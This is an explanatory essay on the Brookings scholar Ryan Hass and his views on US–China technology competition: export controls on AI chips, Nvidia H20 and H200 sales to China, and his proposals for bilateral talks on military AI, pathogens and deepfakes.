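# Ryan Hass on US–China technology rivalry and AI

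## Who is Ryan Hass, and what does he mean by "competitive interdependence"?

Ryan Hass is a former American diplomat who directs the John L. Thornton China Center at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. He writes about US policy toward China, including on advanced chips and the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on them. He wants the United States to compete hard, mostly by building up its own strengths, and he doubts that denying China hardware will stop Chinese AI. He also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on limits and emergency procedures as they compete. Much of this follows from an idea he called "competitive interdependence" in a 2021 book, published more than a year before ChatGPT was released and Washington broadly limited chip sales to China.

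Hass spent about 15 years in the Foreign Service, the US diplomatic corps. His curriculum vitae (Brookings, 2025) lists consular work in Seoul, two years in the State Department's Taiwan office, two years of Mandarin training, and a posting to the political section of the Beijing embassy from 2009 to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinated foreign policy for President Barack Obama. He joined Brookings in 2017 and took over its China Center in July 2023. His staff biography, Brookings' *Ryan Hass*, also lists a chair in Taiwan studies and advisory posts at McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group. Both firms advise companies doing business abroad, which is relevant because Hass favours open trade.

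Hass credits diplomacy with making him more pragmatic and less ideological. He told the Asia Experts Forum that diplomats nudge the other side in small steps, and that absolute victory comes only at the end of terrible wars. Years of meetings with Chinese officials also left him sceptical that Beijing is executing a master plan. The officials seemed to him to be working things out as they went, much as Americans were.

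Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it. The goods at issue here are advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Decoupling, which goes much further, means deliberately cutting the trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies, here mainly in technology. A government can control a handful of products without decoupling, though controls on enough products start to have the same effect. Track I diplomacy means official talks between governments, and Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, such as the AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

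### The argument of *Stronger*

Hass set out the idea of competitive interdependence in *Stronger* (2021), published seven weeks into Joe Biden's presidency. The term describes a relationship in which two rivals compete hard, yet each can gain or suffer from what the other does. In Kathryn Putz's interview for the Carter Center, *Ryan Hass on His New Book "Stronger"*, he said the competition would last because the two countries have different political and economic systems, both see themselves as leaders, and their interests collide over Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. He said the interdependence would last because neither country can get away from the other. He pointed to some $700 billion a year in two-way trade, more than $400 billion in sales by American firms inside China, and research so entangled that he found it hard to imagine one country rising while the other fell.

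From this he concluded that interdependence "should bound competition for both sides". The word "should" makes this both advice and a forecast. The advice against trying to ruin a rival whose ruin would harm you too is sound enough. The forecast is shakier, since governments sometimes accept harm to themselves to hurt an opponent, and dependence also gives each side something to threaten the other with. Hass later described the concept modestly, telling the Asia Experts Forum that it was a framing device and not a cure-all. It was useful for separating the disputes that nobody can reconcile from the problems that will hurt or help both countries together.

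Hass's standard example of an irreconcilable dispute is Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. He calls such issues zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. He expects no compromise on Taiwan that would satisfy both sides, so the task is to manage the dispute without a war.

The book's title is a claim about relative power. At Brookings' launch event for *Stronger* (2021), the journalist Evan Osnos asked how Hass could defend it, given the state of American politics ten weeks after the attack on the Capitol. Hass answered that authoritarian systems are good at advertising their strengths and concealing their weaknesses, while democracies do the opposite, so a casual observer will misjudge both. He then compared the two countries. The United States had oceans on two sides and friendly neighbours on the others, an economy $7 trillion larger than China's, and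 a share of world output that had barely moved in 20 years. China had 14 neighbours and territorial disputes with five countries. It relied on imported food and energy, which travelled over sea lanes its navy could not yet protect. Its debt load had doubled within a decade, and its demographic decline would grow steeper. (He told Putz that China had around eight workers for every retiree at the time and would have two by 2050.) He valued America's domestic dynamism, global prestige and alliances most. He said China had one ally "with an asterisk", North Korea.

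Hass argues that anxiety about China harms American policy. He borrows a phrase from James Schlesinger, a Cold War defence secretary, who observed that Americans treated their Soviet counterparts as if they were ten feet tall. In the companion essay *China Is Not Ten Feet Tall* (2021), Hass noted that Chinese state media were among the most eager promoters of the story that China was about to overtake a faltering America. At the Brookings launch, he said that a government that overrates its rival tries to counter every Chinese move everywhere and stops pursuing its own agenda. It sends senior officials abroad to warn countries such as Vietnam, which has dealt with China for thousands of years and needs no warning. Allies hear the alarm, suspect that Washington knows something they do not, and begin to hedge.

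He added that Americans had feared decline six times in 70 years and had come out of the first five stronger. This is the weakest part of his case, because five recoveries are a short record and none involved an opponent like China. Hass himself wrote in 2023 that no country since the Second World War had come as close as China to matching American power.

### Running faster

In *Stronger*, Hass wrote that the United States would do better by "concentrating on strengthening itself than by seeking to slow down China". Kaiser Kuo, the host of Sinica Podcast's *Ryan Hass on his new book, 'Stronger'*, summed up the book's prescription as "running faster instead of trying to trip the other guy".

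His main reason, as he told the economist David Dollar in Brookings' *Anxiety about China's rise will only hinder America's response*, is that Washington can control its own path but not China's. Running faster means public spending on basic and applied research at its historical level, better schooling and health care, a stronger safety net, and openness to foreign people and ideas. Hass has since taken up that openness in *Vying for Talent*, a podcast he hosts with the China analyst Jude Blanchette about the role of skilled people in the rivalry.

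The other reason is the harm that outright hostility would do. Hass told Putz that it would raise defence spending at the expense of everything else, feed racism against Asian Americans, strain the world economy, and isolate Washington from its friends, none of whom wanted to join a bloc against China. He was equally firm that concessions would fail, because he expected Beijing to respond by testing how far it could go.

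The book also lists problems that neither country can solve alone: pandemic disease, global recession, climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. Hass's favourite precedent is smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate at the height of the Cold War because each stood to gain. He suggested that a worldwide network to spot new viruses early would likewise serve both the United States and China, but he would not predict that they would build one. COVID-19 had given him reason for caution. He told the Asia Experts Forum that the pandemic had not brought Washington and Beijing together, as many analysts had assumed a mortal threat to humanity would. The two governments kept to their habit of confrontation even though both countries suffered for it. A shared danger is therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and anyone proposing joint work on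 AI has to explain what else would lead the two countries to cooperate.

### Technology in the book and at its launch

*Stronger* has a chapter on technology competition and lists AI among the subjects for sustained talks with Beijing. At the book's Brookings launch, CNN correspondent Kylie Atwood raised the hawkish objection, asking Hass why the United States should work with China on AI when it could do so with Japan and South Korea. Hass first answered that persistent diplomacy sometimes changes what the other side chooses, as he had seen over Ebola, Iran and North Korea. His second answer, which does not depend on Beijing agreeing to anything, was that a visible willingness to work with China makes allies more comfortable working with Washington, because they need not fear joining an anti-China coalition. He added that if the effort fails, the world will know whom to blame.

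US law tightly restricts cooperation with China's space programme. When asked about space, Hass predicted that excluding China would lead it to run a parallel programme rather than limit its ambitions, and that both countries would progress more slowly and waste effort duplicating each other's work. His later doubts about the October 2022 chip controls start from much the same idea.

He applied the logic to Beijing as well. He told Putz that self-sufficiency was one of the worst temptations facing China's leaders, because leaving the global technology ecosystem would be "hugely disadvantageous" for Chinese firms. A supporter of export controls could treat that as a reason to impose isolation on China. Hass's remarks on space offer a partial reply, that isolation can harm a country without stopping it. The 2021 interviews do not establish how great that harm would be or how long it would last.

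### Is it the Obama policy again?

The historian Sulmaan Wasif Khan, reviewing the book in *Foreign Policy*, objected that it revived an Obama-era approach whose time had passed. The criticism was predictable, since Hass's last government job was in the Obama administration.

Hass rejects that approach in the book. According to the review *Can America Tame the Dragon?*, in Law & Liberty, he says the United States cannot return to the China policy of the presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama. He credits the Trump administration with seeing that something had changed under Xi Jinping and with making room to question old assumptions, but judges that its tariffs raised American prices and did not change Chinese behaviour. He also insists that China's intentions are not benign and that Beijing wants to weaken and eventually end America's alliances in Asia. At the Brookings launch, he rejected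 the older habit of using cooperation to soften competition and said the two countries should work together only where it serves each of them.

This answers part of the objection, since the aims and tone do differ from those of the Obama years. But as evidence that cooperation with Beijing works, Hass cites the Paris climate agreement, the Ebola response and sanctions on North Korea, all from his own time at the White House. He told Putz that "if we were able to do it before," he was confident it could happen again. Khan's complaint is that China was different then, so these examples don't answer it.

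The review in Law & Liberty was friendlier, and its doubts were narrower and more directly about technology. It accepted that Washington cannot force China off its state-led economic model, but asked whether Hass underrates how far Beijing speeds up its progress by stealing intellectual property and penetrating American research, and how much Washington can do to limit companies such as Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer. Hass acknowledges these problems. But improving America's own performance helps less if China can copy its advances, and some of the remedies look much like attempts to hold China back.

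### From the book to 2026

As relations worsened, Hass and two Brookings colleagues, Kim and Bader, restated his central idea in *A Course Correction in America's China Policy* (2022). They argued that competition is at the core of the relationship, but that treating rivalry as the whole of it deprives Washington of useful tools. Hass went further in *What America Wants From China* (2023), where he complained that American officials could say what they wanted to avoid, a new cold war or a hot one, but not what outcome they sought.

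Hass himself argued for a working international system that included China. He said the United States should also keep forces strong enough to deter an attack and "sustain an overall edge over China in technological innovation", especially in fields that matter for national security. He argued that excluding China had failed before. From the late 1940s through the 1970s, China was outside the American-led order, and its leaders grew embittered and armed Washington's adversaries. China was poor then and could do only limited harm, but that is no longer true. He also asked readers to look past Xi, who was 70, to successors who might again choose between integration and self-reliance. He wanted the two governments to work out rules that included limits on AI-enabled weapons.

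The essay goes further than *Stronger* in one respect. A technological edge is relative, so a country can keep one by advancing or by holding its rival back. The goal therefore leaves room for some controls that the running metaphor seems to discourage. Competitive interdependence also needs Beijing's consent. Hass expected "grudging acceptance" because China's development depends on foreign capital, technology and markets. Part of his evidence was what Chinese leaders and scholars say in private, which outsiders cannot check. By 2025 he sounded less sure. In Chen and colleagues' *Does the United States need a China rethink?* (2025), a set of reviews of a book by Melanie Sisson, he wrote that Sisson may overstate how far Beijing will accept limits on its ambitions, citing its state-led economy and its coercion in the South China Sea.

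His estimate of Chinese strength rose too. *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself* (2025), which he wrote with Blanchette for *Foreign Affairs*, reported that in 2023 China made close to 60 percent of the world's electric vehicles and 80 percent of its batteries. It also cited an estimate that China was amassing weapons five to six times faster than the United States. Hass and Blanchette still judged the United States to be ahead in economic dynamism, global influence and innovation. They argued that China tends to lead where the United States has badly underinvested, as in 5G mobile networks. This restates the thesis of *Stronger* with a sharper warning that American neglect is a cause of Chinese success.

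Both halves of Hass's 2021 picture have since come under strain. In October 2025, in a remark that Brookings reproduces, Hass said the "mega-trend" of the relationship is that each country is trying to reduce its dependence on the other and insulate itself. In May 2026, he described President Trump as using a trade truce for this purpose. If the two countries succeed, less interdependence will remain to limit their competition.

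The American advantages look less secure as well. In his review of Sisson's book, Hass warned that America undermines its own appeal when it attacks allies, repels foreign students and destroys its aid agency. His China Center colleague Jonathan Czin went further in *An America adrift risks falling behind China* (2026). He wrote that future administrations will not be able to rely on alliances, soft power, or a favourable balance of military and technological strength, which are nearly the same assets Hass had used to justify his book's title.

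## Does Hass think export controls and decoupling work?

Hass thinks that decoupling would harm the United States and that the Biden administration's broad October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China have largely backfired. He does not oppose export controls as such. In *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* (January 2019), he and Zach Balin, a research assistant at Brookings, rejected decoupling but called for strict protection of a few technologies.

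### The 2019 paper

Hass and Balin objected to calling AI an "arms race". They thought the term obscured a larger trend, in which the United States and China were both pulling away from everyone else. Of the world's roughly 4,500 AI companies, about half operated in the United States and a third in China. They argued that if each government treats the other's progress as its own loss, neither has much reason to learn from the other or to work together on shared problems.

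Hass and Balin argued against decoupling by pointing out that the American technology sector produced much of the country's innovation and had deep ties to China's. Researchers in the two countries wrote papers together, and venture capital firms from both invested in AI companies on either side. Borrowing an argument from the analysts Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, Hass and Balin said that cutting the sector off from China would help Chinese competitors, delay breakthroughs and raise prices for Americans. They also feared that the world would split into two technological spheres, with Chinese companies selling mainly to poorer countries and American ones competing for the rich markets. Their argument gives good reason to think decoupling does harm, but because they put no figure on the losses, it can't show that the harm exceeds the benefit of keeping a technology from a rival.

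Hass and Balin accepted that some technologies are worth that cost. They endorsed the "small yard, high fence" approach of Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, who had called for the government to choose a few key technologies and guard them aggressively. An American ban achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell the same machine. Hass and Balin also wanted Washington and its allies to harmonise their export controls and investment screening to limit China's access to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

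The slogan leaves open which technologies belong in the yard, and Hass and Balin did not list them. Advanced AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so a defender of the October 2022 export controls could appeal to the same principle.

### Racing or running side by side

The October 2022 controls banned the sale to China of AI chips as capable as the A100, which Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, released in 2020. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to "maintain as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies.

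Hass answered Sullivan in a short essay for Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection from mid-2025. He argued that talk of an AI race assumes Washington can control, or at least heavily influence, how fast China advances. In his view, export controls had not throttled China, but had made Chinese companies less dependent on American products and set off a national campaign for self-reliance. He also thought that by imposing the controls, Washington had used up a threat it could have saved to help deter Beijing from attacking Taiwan.

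He concluded that the two countries would be "running side-by-side" for the foreseeable future and that neither was likely to gain a decisive edge. China produced four times as many graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States, and its government was willing to spend heavily. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, and he expected it to stay about that narrow.

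Hass ties racing to export controls more closely than he should. He attacks the assumption that the United States can control how fast China advances. The policy of holding China back depends on that assumption, but a country can race without it, and Hass himself recommended "running faster" in *Stronger*. American officials also use the idea of a race for domestic purposes. Introducing the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, Hass noted that the Trump administration invoked the race to justify producing more energy and regulating AI companies less.

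His guests had other objections to the word "race". Kyle Chan, the China Center's technology specialist, said that American labs are fixated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. He said China mostly wants to spread AI through its factories, hospitals and government offices. Hass's essay, by contrast, described the leading labs of both countries as pushing toward AGI in parallel. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher who had worked with Hass in the Obama administration, thought the race was partly a way for Washington to justify decisions it had already made, and a more genuine motive in Beijing.

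A few months' lead matters much more if the leader can use it to pull further ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes a dispute about AI that builds its own successors. The AI company Anthropic and many supporters of controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power before such AI arrives. Others, including Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, see it as one more step in ordinary progress. Hass's prediction that nobody will gain a decisive edge fits the second view, but he does not argue for that view. China's engineers and state money should keep it close if progress is gradual, but they may not help much if the first country to automate AI research then advances much faster than the other.

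### Did the controls slow China down?

The evidence against Hass is strongest on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) compared the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On less generous assumptions, the figure starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent.

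The quality of individual chips explains part of this. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025, and CFR expected the gap to grow to seventeen times by late 2027. Chinese factories could not advance beyond a manufacturing generation that Nvidia had moved on from after 2020, because the United States and its allies restrict exports of the machines needed to make more advanced chips.

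These forecasts come from an article that argues for keeping the controls, and they compare the output of two companies rather than the computing power available to developers in each country. Chinese developers had other sources. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Smugglers brought in Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies rented American computing power in overseas data centres. Counting all the computing power available to Chinese firms, Rhodium Group estimated that the United States would have six or seven times as much in 2027 if Washington does not tighten its controls. That lead is still large, but far smaller than Nvidia's lead over Huawei in output.

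Nobody knows how many chips leaked past the export controls. After a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Chris McGuire wrote in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang could not or would not say how many had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. Megaspeed finished 2023 with $5.7 million in cash but obtained financing to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. On 16 November 2026, the administration began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore and four other countries. It also barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they are not allowed to buy. Hass was therefore judging controls that leaked. Supporters can argue that better enforcement would have worked, but leaks on this scale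 are also a reason to doubt that any such controls can be fully enforced.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, gives both sides evidence. Melanie Sisson, writing alongside Hass in the Brookings collection, saw its success under American restrictions as a warning that efforts to stifle Chinese technology can have only limited effect. But DeepSeek has repeatedly said that lack of compute is its biggest constraint, most recently, according to CFR, in a December 2025 technical paper. Both points can be true, because a company short of chips can build an excellent model that would have been better with more chips.

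When Hass asked on the June 2026 podcast whether the controls were working, Chan said that they were in the near term, because they limit Chinese labs' compute, slow their progress and make it harder for them to train models on an American scale. Hass didn't give his own view, but he assumed in his question that limited compute had forced Chinese developers to design for efficiency. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that the controls failed to slow them.

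### Why the gap between models does not settle it

Hass's figures of 9.3 and 1.7 percent show that Chinese models were catching up while the controls were in force. With unrestricted access to chips, those models might have been ahead, so the figures alone are not enough to judge the controls. Controls also take time to work. Chinese developers can keep using chips they already own, and Nvidia could still sell them a weaker chip, the H20. CFR estimates that the compute used to train a leading model has grown about fourfold each year since 2018, so a country that cannot add chips quickly will feel the shortage more over time.

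A test score also measures only how well a model performs, not how many customers the developer can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run. Chan pointed out that AI agents, which run a model repeatedly to complete long tasks, need a great deal of compute long after training.

This also weakens the case made by supporters of the controls, because an advantage in compute is only a means to an advantage in AI. Four years after the controls began, the advantage in AI is modest. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model's developer keeps them private.) Epoch AI, a research group, found a wider gap in cybersecurity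 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Raschka's comparison leaves out any stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true lead may be longer. Edelman said on the podcast that the lead was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask.

The larger gap in cybersecurity matters because Chan said the United States should keep a lead in that field. He did not want Washington to pursue a lead in every field regardless of the consequences, and he warned that too radical a split between the two countries' AI industries could backfire. He said American developers like cheap Chinese models that they can modify, and Chinese developers like Anthropic's model, Claude.

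So Hass is right that the controls did not throttle China, if throttling means holding it well behind. But many supporters never promised that. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to a critic of the controls, called them a "speed bump" and one tool among many. Hass could probably accept Wessner's argument in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home.

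### Did they speed up self-reliance?

Hass concedes that Beijing wanted technological self-reliance long before October 2022, but he claims that its campaign then became larger and faster than it would otherwise have been. This is plausible, but he gives no figures, and nobody can observe what China would have done without the US controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already restricted foreign companies' access to the market as domestic companies became more capable.

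Chan agreed with Hass about the direction of the effect. He said the controls had given Chinese policymakers and chip companies a strong incentive to rebuild almost the whole semiconductor supply chain at home, which he thought no country had ever done. Edelman wondered whether Xi Jinping would have found enough domestic support for such a costly project without American pressure, but said we may never know.

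Greater effort may not bring greater success, however. In 2019, Hass and Balin listed pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic components among China's possible weaknesses, because it would cut those companies off from better suppliers. Chan also doubted that China could catch up fully. He compared its chip industry to a fast train chasing a bullet train, though he thought it might make chips good enough to keep Chinese AI advancing. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on the machines that make chips limits what Huawei can sell them. Hass's essay treats the two kinds of control as one, but his argument about self-reliance applies better to the ban on chips.

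Rhodium Group projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies, and its projections depend heavily on Chinese manufacturing.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies may rent compute from American ones | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: no smuggling, no remote access, no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

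The 2027 figures are evidence against Hass's view that Washington has little influence over China's pace, at least as far as compute sets that pace. The 2030 figures fit his view better. If China's chip industry would grow quickly under strict controls but slowly under looser ones, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would have widened the lead for only a few years. If Beijing will push its chip industry just as hard whatever Washington does, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every case.

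### The H20, the H200 and leverage over Taiwan

Since 2025, the Trump administration has come close to testing Hass's argument about leverage by offering China better chips. It began with the H20, a degraded version of Nvidia's more powerful H200. In April 2025, the administration said it would ban H20 sales to China. In July, it allowed them in return for 15 percent of the revenue, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the reversal partly as an admission that China's own leverage, including its licences for critical raw materials, worked. Chinese officials then summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged security risks in the H20, a signal to Chinese buyers not to buy it.

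In December 2025, Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. In Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*, Hass called the decision "unconscionable" for anyone who thinks in terms of great-power competition and measures dominance by AI superiority. He added that Trump seemed more interested in opportunities for American business and in avoiding conflict with China. Hass had spent years criticising that way of thinking about competition, so he was explaining why others were outraged, without saying whether he himself approved of the sale.

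Beijing was reluctant to buy the chips. Within days, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, complained that "they're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). By May 2026, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's commerce ministry was reportedly holding them up, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. Trump and Xi met that month, but the US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) explained that Beijing could tolerate the existing controls because they force Chinese companies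 to use Chinese chips.

Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had US approval for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

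In December 2025, CFR called China's refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That looks less convincing now, since Washington offered much better chips and Beijing still restricted them for most of a year. Beijing may again be holding out for something better, but waiting hurts Chinese companies, which are short of compute.

All this makes the leverage Hass wanted Washington to keep hard to recover. A threat to cut off chips can deter Beijing only if Chinese companies depend on them, and Beijing now turns chips away to prevent such dependence. But Hass was criticising what Washington gave up in 2022, when Chinese companies did depend on American chips. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. Beijing might have ended that dependence anyway, or the controls might have prompted it to, and its behaviour since 2025 fits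 both explanations. One Chinese social media commentator implied the second after the H200 decision by pointing out that Washington could permit sales one day and ban them the next.

It is also unclear how much such a threat would affect a decision about war. In 2025, China's limits on rare earths briefly paralysed some American factories and pushed Trump to cut tariffs, which showed that a supplier can extract concessions. But that was a trade dispute, and a government prepared to fight for Taiwan would already have accepted far greater losses. Selling chips to create dependence also has a drawback, because the buyer keeps them. CFR estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029, and a stock of that size would soften the effect of any later cut-off. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an invasion would probably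 stop the supply whatever Washington decided. As Hass suggests, relying on those chips would give China one more reason not to invade, but much of the deterrent would come from the war's effect on supply rather than from an American threat.

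## What limits on AI and what crisis channels does he propose?

Hass doubts that the United States can stop China from building powerful AI, so he wants the two governments to agree on how they use it. He made most of his proposals in two short articles in early 2024, a few months after Biden and Xi met in California and endorsed official talks on AI. He doesn't ask for a treaty or a limit on how capable AI may become in either article.

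### Launch decisions, testing, data and labels

Hass wrote the first article, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, with Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy. They began with the problem that "AI" can mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse. The two governments had also described their new talks differently. The White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI, while China's state news agency reported only that there would be a dialogue. Webster and Hass expected the talks to become another forum for airing grievances unless officials chose specific problems to work on.

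Webster and Hass put military AI first. They thought it unrealistic to ask either country's armed forces to give up AI, because both already use it in autopilots, targeting systems and intelligence analysis. They proposed common expectations about how rigorously each country tests an AI-enabled system before fielding it. For an early success, they suggested a shared understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024.

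Webster and Hass's proposal on data was more ambitious. American and Chinese researchers could learn more about disease or climate by pooling their data, but each government worries about what a rival could do with its citizens' genomes or its satellite readings. Some techniques let a developer train a model on data without seeing the sensitive parts. Webster and Hass suggested that experts from both countries write standards for such sharing, starting with a few fields where security fears are the main obstacle. Both governments would still have to trust the techniques. Hass left the idea out of his second article.

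Webster and Hass also wanted the two countries to make their systems for labelling or watermarking AI-generated media as compatible as possible, because labels do little good if each country adopts its own system. Compatible labels would help people recognise material from companies that follow the rules, but would do less against propagandists, who can use tools that add no label.

Webster and Hass wanted to keep two subjects off the agenda. The first was American export controls. Beijing wanted relief from them, but the Biden administration was so committed to them that Webster and Hass called any attempt to settle the matter in these talks a nonstarter. The second was China's use of AI for domestic surveillance, to which Washington objected. Webster and Hass thought that condemning it in the talks, however justified, would lead to a dead end.

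### Weapons, infrastructure, pathogens and deepfakes

In April 2024, Hass and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief earlier in the Biden administration, published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* with Brookings. They extended the principle of human control from nuclear launch to AI-enabled weapons generally. They wanted the two governments to discuss how to keep appropriate human oversight of these weapons and use them within international law, so that a machine's action would not cause an escalation neither side intended.

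Hass and Kahl then turned to dangers that both countries face at home. AI could help someone attack hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, electrical grids or air traffic control, or develop and release a dangerous pathogen. They hoped that discussing these dangers would lead to joint safety measures.

The two articles raise the idea of a crisis channel only for deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. If a fake video that appears to come from China spreads during an American election, Washington will want to know who made it and why. Hass and Kahl asked what channel the governments should use to clarify their intentions in such a case, and where the limits of acceptable state behaviour lie, but they did not design the channel. A denial from Beijing would prove little by itself, since a government that had made the video would deny it too. The channel would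 be more useful if the Chinese authorities could trace the video to a private source and share the evidence.

### Why choose narrow subjects?

Speaking in July 2026 in Brookings' *From Geneva*, Hass said that progress would depend on where the two governments identify "mutual vulnerability and mutual risk", as well as mutual interest. He thought cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure concerned them most at the time. A shared danger had not been enough to produce agreement during COVID-19, so Hass now looks for a problem small enough for officials to act on while the rest of the relationship is bad.

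In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also want to keep export controls out of the talks, along with open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese institute that runs the unofficial AI dialogue with Brookings, has similarly suggested a structured discussion of shared risks instead of an attempt to cover all of AI governance.

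Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, tested the idea in a small poll that he published in September 2026. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve possible subjects. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading subjects included nuclear risk, non-state actors, and AI's possible help with chemical or biological weapons. The results support Hass's choice of nuclear launch and pathogens, but they can't settle the matter because the poll covered only thirteen people, found mostly through one man's contacts.

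Under the narrow approach, Beijing may see little reason to help with American concerns while Washington refuses to discuss chips, Beijing's largest complaint. Kimmel answers that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic talks and should keep them there. A more serious gap is that neither of Hass's 2024 articles mentions the possibility that developers lose control of an advanced AI system. Webster and Hass advised officials to set aside "nebulous concerns", which was reasonable for a first meeting in 2024 but is less reasonable now that Xi himself has spoken of technological loss of control.

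### Can either side check a promise about military AI?

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program decides when to fire. Neither military is likely to let the other inspect its software, and an update could make any inspection out of date the next day. Kimmel points to the pledge the two governments made during Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. He calls it short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither country trusts the other to judge intent. Edelman credits Hass with having in effect run the 2015 visit.

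Webster and Hass do not explain how anyone would verify the military limits they propose. Even without verification, a government may want to keep some of these promises for its own sake. A leader who lets software launch nuclear weapons gives up control of the gravest decision he could face, although a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to automate retaliation. Proper testing also protects the army that does it, because a faulty weapon can kill its own side.

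The reply is weaker for conventional weapons. A drone that fires without waiting for a person may destroy one that waits, so each military has a reason to loosen human control if it suspects that the other has done so. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview that Hass conducted in May 2026, Kyle Chan warned of this pressure to adopt military AI quickly at the expense of safety and oversight. He thought neither country was likely to accept binding limits. Each side could still learn from an unverified statement what the other considers reckless, but a prudent general would not rely on it.

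MacCarthy and Schonander avoid much of the problem by proposing only that the two countries exchange technical best practices, without negotiating a deal. Such an exchange leaves little for either country to cheat on, but it does not restrain either of them.

### A downed aircraft

Hass and Balin warned in 2019 that AI could contribute to military miscalculation. On the June 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman described how that might happen. A plane goes down, or an anti-aircraft system that uses some AI misfires, and nobody can explain what happened. Each country already suspects that the other fields AI before it is ready. AI has also sped up decisions, leaving less time to talk before someone retaliates.

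Edelman did not specify the details. Suppose a Chinese air-defence battery that uses AI to identify targets shoots down an American patrol plane over the South China Sea. Within minutes, American commanders nearby would need to know whether other batteries were about to fire and whether they could safely send a rescue aircraft. Within hours, the White House would want to know whether anyone in Beijing had ordered the attack. Beijing would need to know whether approaching American planes were looking for survivors or preparing to strike. It would also need to find out what its own battery had done, but the crew might know only that their screen had shown a hostile aircraft. Engineers could need weeks to learn why the software made the mistake.

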